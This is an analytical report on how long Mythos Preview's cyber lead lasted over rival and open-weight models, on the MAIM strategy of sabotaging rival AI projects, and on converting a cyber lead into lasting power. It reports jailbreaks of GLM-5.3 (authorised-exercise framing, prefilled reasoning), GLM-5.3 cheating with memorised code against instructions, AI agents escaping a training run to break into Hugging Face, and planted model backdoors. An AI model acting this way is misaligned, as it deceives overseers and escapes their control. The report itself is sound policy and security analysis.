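The length of Mythos Preview's lead depends on which of three events counts as its end. A rival company matched it on some tests, Anthropic released a comparable model to the public with safeguards, and a Chinese company published the weights of a model that came close to it. Only published weights let an attacker remove the safeguards altogether.

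| What ended the head start | Model | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival company matched Mythos Preview | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | By the end of April | At most 23 | It was still well behind at writing exploits |
| Anthropic released a comparable model widely | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Safeguards restricted its use for attacks |
| An open-weight model reached a similar level | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 | It came close on one exploit test but not on others |

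GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the hardest of AISI's short hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. AISI had tested the early version of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.5 was close only to that version, so Anthropic's lead may have been longer than the roughly three weeks implied by these scores.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later compared GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, scoring 76.5% in a table Z.ai published in mid-August. Anthropic's lead over its closest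 rival therefore lasted about three weeks for hacking puzzles and at most about four months for exploits.

From 9 June the public could use Fable 5, which was newer than Mythos Preview, but that date matters less than it seems to because the model's safeguards restricted the kind of work that attackers wanted. Such safeguards also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's models because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests (Axios).

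### Measuring a lag in months

Testers convert a benchmark score into a lag in months by finding the older model that a new one equals and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, used this method. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and ten attempts at its simulated company network, The Last Ones.

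CAISI combines several benchmarks into a single score, much as Epoch AI does. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would instead solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI then looks for the American model with the nearest score.

| Open-weight model | Test | Level it reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
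| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | Not named | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

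The DeepSeek figure for all subjects comes from an evaluation CAISI (2026) published in May. Both models were further behind in general ability than on short cyber tasks.

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than that on the simulated network. AISI has not published the details of its 2025 tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing comes from the choice of models.

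If the narrowing is real, defenders would fix a smaller share of the flaws they find. By the earlier head-start formula, defenders with a repair time of two months would fix 67% to 80% of the flaws they find in a head start of six to ten months. With a four-month head start they would fix only half, and with a seven-month head start 71%.

A lag measured on release day is also the shortest it will be until the next open-weight model comes out. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model in June, but a month later that model was five months old. In June, the method could show that open-weight models had reached the level of February's best, but not when they would reach Mythos Preview, which was a much larger step. AISI gave the same warning.

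### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early test of whether open-weight models could follow that step. The company released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the model together before that date in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the top of the scale, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

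Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, completing 17 steps on average and finishing the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's average puts it about five months behind, since it was close to the 16 steps that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a model five months older. The lag is only about three months if measured by the best attempt, because Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack, was about three months older than Kimi K3.

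UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited what they could run. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the work.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, the two share a base model, and all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on the results. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. If Z.ai's account is right, a developer can quickly make a model much better at writing exploits without training a new one from scratch.

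In the table below, the rows marked "Z.ai" are the developer's own results.

| Test | Who tested GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | Z.ai | 84.5% | Near the ceiling | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, steps reached | Z.ai | 54.4% | 57.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, attempts that ran chosen code | Anthropic | 50 of 410 (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%) | Not reported |
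| ExploitGym, exploits in two hours | Z.ai | 105 of 869 | 157 of 898 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, exploits in six hours | Z.ai | 130 of 869 | Not comparable | 247 |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | Irregular | At most 23% | 29.2% | 36.7% |

The Mythos 5 scores in the CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym rows also come from Z.ai's table. Z.ai labels them Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes them to Mythos 5.

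CyberGym gives a model a description of an old flaw and asks for an input that makes the program crash. This is not quite the same as finding flaws, though CyberGym is the usual evidence that open-weight models have caught up at that. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by about 11 of the 1,507 flaws, which could be chance. Even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest possible score, so CyberGym can no longer show which model is ahead.

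ExploitBench still separates the models, but Z.ai counted every step that GLM-5.3 reached in any of three runs, and CAISI may have scored Mythos Preview less generously. Two other models have higher scores in Z.ai's table than in CAISI's July assessment (24.4% and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 40.0% and 38.1% for Opus 4.8). GLM-5.3 would therefore probably score about 52% on CAISI's scale, five points below Mythos Preview but well above GPT-5.5.

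Anthropic's comparison, published in September, found an even smaller gap between the models. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. But the test may have understated Mythos Preview's ability. In 123 attempts in Lee and Brumley's original study, the model exploited 18 different flaws to run its own code. Its success rate was therefore at least about 15%, and probably higher, since it likely exploited some flaws twice.

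*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes further tests by Anthropic, in which researchers had GLM-5.3 look for unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Over a day, with less than an hour of human attention, the model found several and chained them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. On an internal benchmark of 100 exploitation tasks, however, it took full control of the program in only 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

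Anthropic wants governments to test powerful open-weight models, so it benefits from showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but not from showing that a cheaper competitor nearly equals its own restricted model. CAISI, which has no product to sell, reached a similar conclusion on 17 September. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in cyber, or roughly level with the best American models of April.

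GLM-5.3 did worse at long attacks. The security research firm Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, a set of 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once. Its average success rate is therefore at most three in 13, or 23%, below the 29.2% reported for Mythos Preview. Irregular may have changed the scenarios between the two tests, however. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 completed none. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate assessments, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

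Five months or so, from 7 April to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, is therefore a fair estimate of the lag in writing exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview's lead lasted longer for long attacks and for the wider range of software in ExploitGym. Mythos 5 had been out for 80 days when GLM-5.3's weights were published, and none of the open-weight models in Z.ai's own table came close to it at writing exploits.

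### Finding flaws in new code

In November, the Israeli company A Security tested models on web applications it had generated for the test, so no model could have seen the code in training. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The other closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did worse.

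Each application had only 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws found and 86% is 12. The models also worked inside A Security's four-agent harness and started from a list of 100 leads, and the company tested no Anthropic model. The result is good evidence that open-weight models can find ordinary web flaws as well as many commercial models can, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find flaws like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

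Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports a test on ten break-ins that depended on unpublished flaws, one of which allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, did better than Opus 4.6, so by that measure there was hardly any lag.

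### What biases the figures

Memory can inflate scores on open-source code. When Irregular planted flaws in such code, GLM-5.3 could compare the altered code with the original it had seen in training. According to Help Net Security, code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. The model repeatedly wrote out code from memory even after Irregular told it not to. Closed models use memory in the same way, so this bias may not change the lag much, but it makes all the models look better at finding unknown flaws than they are.

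Release dates can mislead too, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Anthropic's launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. To measure the gap between two laboratories, one would need to know when each finished its model. How long defenders were ahead depends instead on when defenders and attackers each got access. GLM-5.3 existed by 14 August, but most attackers could not download it until two weeks later.

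Testers also make choices that favour one side. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have overstated their lag slightly. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and adjusted the ExploitGym time limit for each model's speed. Testers usually run the American models without system-level safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities but not how much of them an outside user could access.

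That distinction works in favour of open-weight models. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request in Anthropic's tests, but Kumari reports that it complied 64% of the time when researchers described the request as an authorised exercise, and 92% of the time when they also wrote the start of its reasoning. Within days of the launch, several developers published versions with the refusals largely removed. GLM-5.3 may therefore be the best model available to an attacker who can't get past the safeguards on Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 scores higher.

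All of these comparisons leave out unannounced models. A government could secretly train an open-weight model further on its own collection of exploits. If China had done that by June, the lag that mattered most to the Pentagon would have been shorter than any published figure. American companies and agencies may also have unreleased models further ahead.

### Cost per task

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

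| | Closed model | Open-weight model of similar skill |
|---|---|---|
| Short task, first pair | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| Short task, second pair | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 |
| One long attempt at a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46, or DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is weaker than GLM-5.2, but an attacker could buy nearly 40 of its long attempts for the price of one by GLM-5.2. The extra attempts help when a task needs luck or many parallel searches, but much less when the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

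In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $9.54 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, $10.49 with GLM-5.3 and $31.85 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the agents that tested suspected flaws, not the rest of the scan. GLM-5.3 has open weights but cost more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, so open weights don't guarantee a low price.

Anthropic also had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That figure covers one success, and an average would have to include failed attempts at other flaws. An attacker who wants to run the full GLM-5.3 without using Z.ai's servers needs powerful hardware, because the model has 753 billion parameters, but a state or an organised criminal group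 could easily afford to rent it.

### Does each new model reopen the window?

Software contains a finite number of flaws. If the first good model finds most of them, later models will have fewer to find, and the danger will shrink. But if every new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders have to start again each time, with only a few months before an open-weight model catches up.

Timothée Chauvin, a co-author of Epoch AI's June analysis, expects the danger to shrink in the long run. He argues that skilled labour used to be so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the world's code and rarely found the same flaws, so most of the flaws an attacker found stayed usable. AI makes it possible to search nearly all code, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers will have no zero-days left.

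He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it searched. If so, later models could find at most 43% as many in that code, and possibly only 25%. He thinks the share is this high because nobody had looked for flaws in most of this code before, and because severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone who reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for some mistakes that depend on timing or on how a program reuses memory, and for weaknesses in the design of encryption protocols.

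A calculation shows that a more thorough search helps defenders at some stages but not others. Suppose a program has 1,000 severe flaws, attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find.

| Share that each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Of those, fixed by defenders | Left for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2 or 3 | About 48 |
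| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | About 562 | About 188 |
| 95% | 950 | About 902 | About 48 |

If both sides find 75% of the flaws, the middle of Chauvin's range, attackers with an equally good model would have about four times as many usable flaws as when both sides searched very little. The number falls back to the old level only when both sides find 95%. As Chauvin also points out, two groups using similar models would find many of the same flaws, so attackers would have fewer than the table shows. Defenders who search first can also repair flaws before attackers start looking, but only if they can find and patch them quickly.

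The 70% to 80% estimate is one expert's guess, and he says the number is hard to know. In principle, researchers could check it by comparing two independent searches. If Mythos Preview had found 75 of the 100 flaws that another team found separately, it would probably have found about 75% of the total. That figure would be too high if both searches missed the same difficult flaws. Outsiders can't yet make the comparison from the companies' hashed ledgers.

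The evidence so far is mixed. cURL fits Chauvin's argument, since Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in code that several other AI tools had already searched. Firefox fits it less well, because Mythos Preview found many more flaws after Opus 4.6 had searched the code, although the second search may have been much larger. The browser flaws that GLM-5.3 found in one day also fit the argument poorly, because browser makers had been able to use Mythos Preview for months by then. Anthropic also reported exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices.

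Programmers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Chauvin answers that developers will search new code with AI before they release it, so it will ship with few flaws. Large companies can probably do this, but it is less likely to happen at a small medical device manufacturer or in old equipment that nobody updates.

Even if models run out of new flaws to find, better models could make old flaws more dangerous. According to Epoch AI, two companies in Project Glasswing, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noticed that Mythos Preview could chain several minor flaws into a serious exploit. A flaw that defenders reasonably ignored in April could therefore become severe enough to fix when a model better at exploiting flaws appears.

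Chauvin expects exploit-writing to favour attackers, and 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, because patches reveal flaws faster than users install them. He notes that vendors and researchers published around 4,000 critical flaws in 2025, while CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws known to be exploited. He thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest. With a cheap open-weight model that writes exploits, they would have that time, even if the model never found a new flaw.

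## Cyber sabotage of rival AI projects

A state with the best cyber model might use its few months of advantage to slow down the AI projects that are about to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known treatment of AI sabotage between states, is mainly about the reverse case, in which countries that are behind sabotage the leader.

### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

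Superintelligence would be AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the only state with it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. The rivals could not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

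A state that followed the strategy would go through roughly these steps:

1. It spies on the rival's project to judge how close it is to a dangerous advance.
2. It warns the rival what it will not accept. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.
3. It secretly sabotages the project.
4. It attacks the project openly by cyber means.
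5. It physically attacks data centres or their power supply, and after that perhaps targets unrelated to AI.

Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down at each step.

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is limited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two with a short equation. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the chance that it succeeds, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of trying. Striking first pays only if V is greater than

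V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If π is 0.5 and I is 1, doubling D from 100 to 200 raises this threshold from 102 to 202, so the fear of retaliation discourages the strike. The paper finds no such effect in a race to AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. A state that holds back doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, so even a very large D gives it no reason to wait. Sabotage is supposed to give states a reason to hold back by making racing less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by striking first, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

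### What sabotage would cost the victim

The damage depends mostly on whether the victim has clean copies of its work and usable machines to run them on. The recovery times below are rough estimates, because no state is publicly known to have attacked an AI lab in these ways.

| Target | What the victim loses | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Computing time and progress since the last good saved version | Days or weeks, if the lab notices |
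| Training data | Time spent finding the corrupted data, and perhaps a repeat of the training | Weeks or months |
| Stored models | Little if there are clean backups, otherwise the whole cost of training | Days with backups, months without |
| Power and cooling | Use of the computers | Hours after a brief outage, months if equipment is wrecked |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) predicts that most sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version. Malware that destroys hardware would have to work on different machines run by different companies, and the operators could switch off the power before it spread everywhere.

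Making a rival distrust its AI model might do more lasting harm than deleting the model. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attacker could insert a hidden backdoor into a model, or just claim to have done so. The victim might then be afraid to use the model for military work, even if its engineers could find nothing wrong.

Physical damage takes much longer to repair than damage from cyber attacks. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that two months later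 the sites still couldn't support customers' applications, and that full recovery could take nearly half a year. By comparison, Ukraine's grid operators restored power within hours after Russia's cyber attacks of 2015 and 2016.

### Theft, and how well labs are protected

Stealing a copy of a model's weights helps the thief catch up but leaves the original intact, so the victim loses its lead but can keep working. A defender of MAIM, commenting on a critique of it, calls such theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it also narrows the gap between the two states. That is true when the follower steals from the leader, but a leader gains little by stealing a weaker model. The thief may also have fewer chips than the victim, and so be unable to run or improve the model on the same scale.

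Theft and sabotage can conflict, because an intruder who is quietly copying each new model would risk losing access by damaging one.

The usual scale for measuring a lab's defences has five security levels (SL) and comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND. A lab at SL1 can keep out amateurs, and one at SL3 can resist criminal syndicates and insiders. A lab at SL5 should be able to stop the most capable states even when it is their top priority. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, says the report identifies 38 distinct attack methods.

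The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that no lab publicly states its level. Evidence from 2025 suggests leading labs were well short of SL5. That May, Anthropic adopted a security standard for its strongest model. It designed the standard to stop criminal groups, but not states that target the company specifically. Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most labs "remarkably lax" in September 2025, though their proposal depends on labs being easy to attack.

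It is hard to tell how much this improved in 2026. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for the top level, appeared that May. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI promised tighter controls over model weights, better isolation of its tests and more monitoring. California sued the company in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes that another agent was escaping during a training run on 20 September, but the run continued for two more hours. No court has tested this allegation. Containing a model is a different job from keeping a state out, but a lab that can't promptly stop a run it knows has gone wrong would probably also be slow to stop a saboteur.

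Protecting the weights is not enough to prevent copying. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model, and an employee could give away some of those methods in a short conversation. A competitor can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and alleged that Alibaba was using them to improve its own models (The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)).

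RAND's levels concern theft, so a lab could score well on them and still be easy to sabotage through its electricity supply. MAIM also creates a reason to keep security weak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. Delaney lists stopping short of SL5 among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. But a lab that leaves itself open to sabotage by a rival is also open to theft by that rival, and probably to some criminals.

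### The delay arithmetic

In this invented example, a leader is six months ahead of its rival, and both progress at the same speed. The leader's hackers then delay the rival by three months.

| Case | Time the rival loses | Time the leader loses | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | None | None | 6 months |
| The sabotage stays hidden | 3 months | None | 9 months |
| The rival discovers it and answers in kind | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
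| It stays hidden, but the rival can copy open models | 1 month | None | 7 months |

In the third case, both countries have lost three months, so the gap between them is unchanged. Any other country has gained three months on both.

The last case assumes that the best open-weight model is always six months behind the leader and that the rival needs a month to adapt it. The rival therefore never has to be more than seven months behind, and it recovers two of the three months it lost. That recovery depends on who publishes the open models. Chinese companies published the leading open models of 2026, so an attack on those companies would also delay the models that others copy.

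The leader can't know in advance which case it will get. If *p* is the chance of discovery and *r* is the delay in months that the rival inflicts in return, the average change in the lead is 3 − *pr* months. When *r* is three, sabotage widens the lead on average unless discovery is certain. When *r* is six, the leader loses ground on average if the chance of discovery is above 50%. A leader that depends on a few large data centres could easily suffer the longer delay. The formula also leaves out the chance of a war.

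A follower needs sabotage to have a bigger effect, because it would have to delay the leader by six months just to catch up. The follower would fall behind again if the leader later progressed faster. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American AI development by at least six months.

The follower must also act in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines the follower's response window as the time it needs to catch up minus the delay in carrying out its response. If catching up takes six months and preparing an attack takes four, the window is two months. Russian hackers took 19 months to prepare their first power cut in Ukraine, so a state that wanted the option of sabotage would probably have to break into its rival's systems years before it needed to attack.

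### Objections and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government could easily misjudge a rival's progress. The rival might hide its data centres or spread the work across many of them, and even a visible project is hard to assess from outside. Developers themselves can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model may also improve a lot after its main training, as GLM-5.3 did at writing exploits.

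Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the uncertainty, and see the threat of sabotage as a way to get rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects anyway, and that poor information would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the alternatives to MAIM have the same problem.

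Critics also doubt that anyone can draw a clear red line. A missile launch is a distinct event, while a lab can automate its research so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation by themselves would be obvious enough, and that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, whereas rivals might not notice gradual automation. MIRI thinks such a recursion could finish before rivals had identified it and responded, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years.

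Even a swift attack might fail if the project can move to other sites or into protected ones. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, for now, frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting them would take time and money away from research, so the threat slows a determined rival even if it doesn't stop it. MIRI's tabletop exercises support the idea of a slowdown. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued at a reduced speed. MIRI had yet to see sabotage halt development in an exercise.

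The threat of a slowdown may be too weak to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten targets outside the project, which brings both sides closer to war.

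Wildeford and Delaney think fear of escalation could keep such threats from being credible, since China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the tension on the race itself, and say small early attacks would show where the limits are. In Schneider's earlier war games, players never retaliated for a cyber attack, which suggests a first act of sabotage might go unanswered. But in her nuclear game, the teams with a powerful exploit took the greatest risks.

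Secrecy makes this signalling harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if the state doesn't know who is responsible. But a lab that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault will learn nothing about anyone's red lines. If it suspects an attack, it still has to work out whose demands to meet.

Delaney, who co-wrote the critique with Wildeford, later estimated a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument can be unlikely to hold overall when each step is only somewhat probable.

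Some critics would set the red line much earlier or drop the threat. MIRI suggests restricting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, both of which are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict progress.

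### Public evidence of sabotage

There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged a rival's AI project to slow it. In 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls on chips, nobody had yet seen such sabotage or even threats of it.

None of the known cases is state cyber sabotage of a rival AI project. The distillation that Anthropic alleges is copying. Iran's drones hit cloud data centres in a war zone, not a competitor's AI project. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but no state directed them. A secret operation against an AI lab still can't be ruled out, mainly because Stuxnet went unnoticed for a long time.

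## Turning a short cyber lead into lasting power

Sabotaging a rival's AI project delays it by months at best. To turn a cyber lead into lasting power, a state has to use the lead to get something it will keep after its rivals have an equally good model. That could be hidden access to their networks, stolen secrets, concessions, control of its own country, or other countries' dependence on its technology.

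### Access planted before the flaws close

An intruder who has installed another way in, such as malware on a router, can keep their access after the original flaw is patched. They must stay hidden, perhaps for years, and the access must still be useful when they need it.

Hackers can already keep long-term access to networks without an AI lead, as Volt Typhoon did in some American networks for at least five years. The United States may be preparing similar access. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* relays a report that the NSA was using AI to find flaws in Chinese networks. The magazine presumes this was for future attacks.

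Staying hidden is the weakest step, because once the victims have an equally good model, they can use it to search for intruders. But eviction is often slow and incomplete. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete malware from hundreds of the routers that Volt Typhoon was using to hide its traffic. This didn't remove the group from the utilities it had entered, and researchers later saw it rebuilding the router network.

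A company may also cut off an intruder's hidden access by accident when it replaces the infected router or moves to another supplier. Because checking too often risks exposure, the intruder may discover the loss only when they try to use the access in a crisis.

### Stolen information

Hackers keep the documents they have copied even after they are removed from a network. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken records from background checks on 21.5 million people. The stolen records included millions of fingerprints, which could help identify American spies for decades. Other secrets, such as a plan for next week's negotiations, lose their value almost immediately.

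Turning intelligence into policy is the hard part. Someone has to find the important document, believe it and be able to act on it. The British knew the German plan for Crete and still lost the island. Crypto AG's owners read other governments' messages for decades, but there is little public evidence that this changed outcomes. AI can help sort large amounts of stolen data, as it did for GTG-1002, but it can't supply troops or factories. Industrial secrets probably offer the best chance of lasting value, because a company can use a stolen design for years if it has the skill to build it.

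The best models are also targets for theft. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China had until recently had limited reasons to steal AI, but that leading models now offered a tactical advantage, especially in cyber. He pointed out that China could not try Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. Keeping a model secret may therefore prolong a lead but also give rivals more reason to steal the model.

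### Threats against infrastructure

A state that has broken into a rival's power grid could try to win concessions by threatening a blackout. With an AI lead, it might have so many ways in that it could reveal a few to prove the threat is real.

Even then, the concession has to last after the attacker loses access. A government that gives way can change its mind once it has patched its systems and removed the intruders. The attacker would need a concession that is hard to reverse, such as ceding territory or dismantling a weapons programme, and governments rarely concede that much to avoid a power cut. Ukraine, for example, kept its pro-European course after two such power cuts.

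A threat could have a permanent effect if it made a government hesitate at a decisive moment. If fear of blackouts delayed an American response to an invasion of Taiwan, China might keep the island long after losing its access to the American grid. But that gain would depend mostly on China's armed forces.

### Surveillance and a seizure of power at home

A ruler or faction that uses a cyber lead at home may need it only briefly, because once it controls the army, police and courts, it can stay in power even after everyone else has the same model.

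*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that a coup has always needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. The report describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A cyber lead mainly contributes to the third.

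In one of their scenarios, plotters hack a country's autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and taking control of others. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, argues that Mythos Preview makes this path seem much closer. In the post's view, the main effect is that fewer people are needed to cause serious disruption at the right moment. Project Glasswing helps by repairing systems before such a group can attack them, but it also lets one private company decide who gets protection, so plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate that company.

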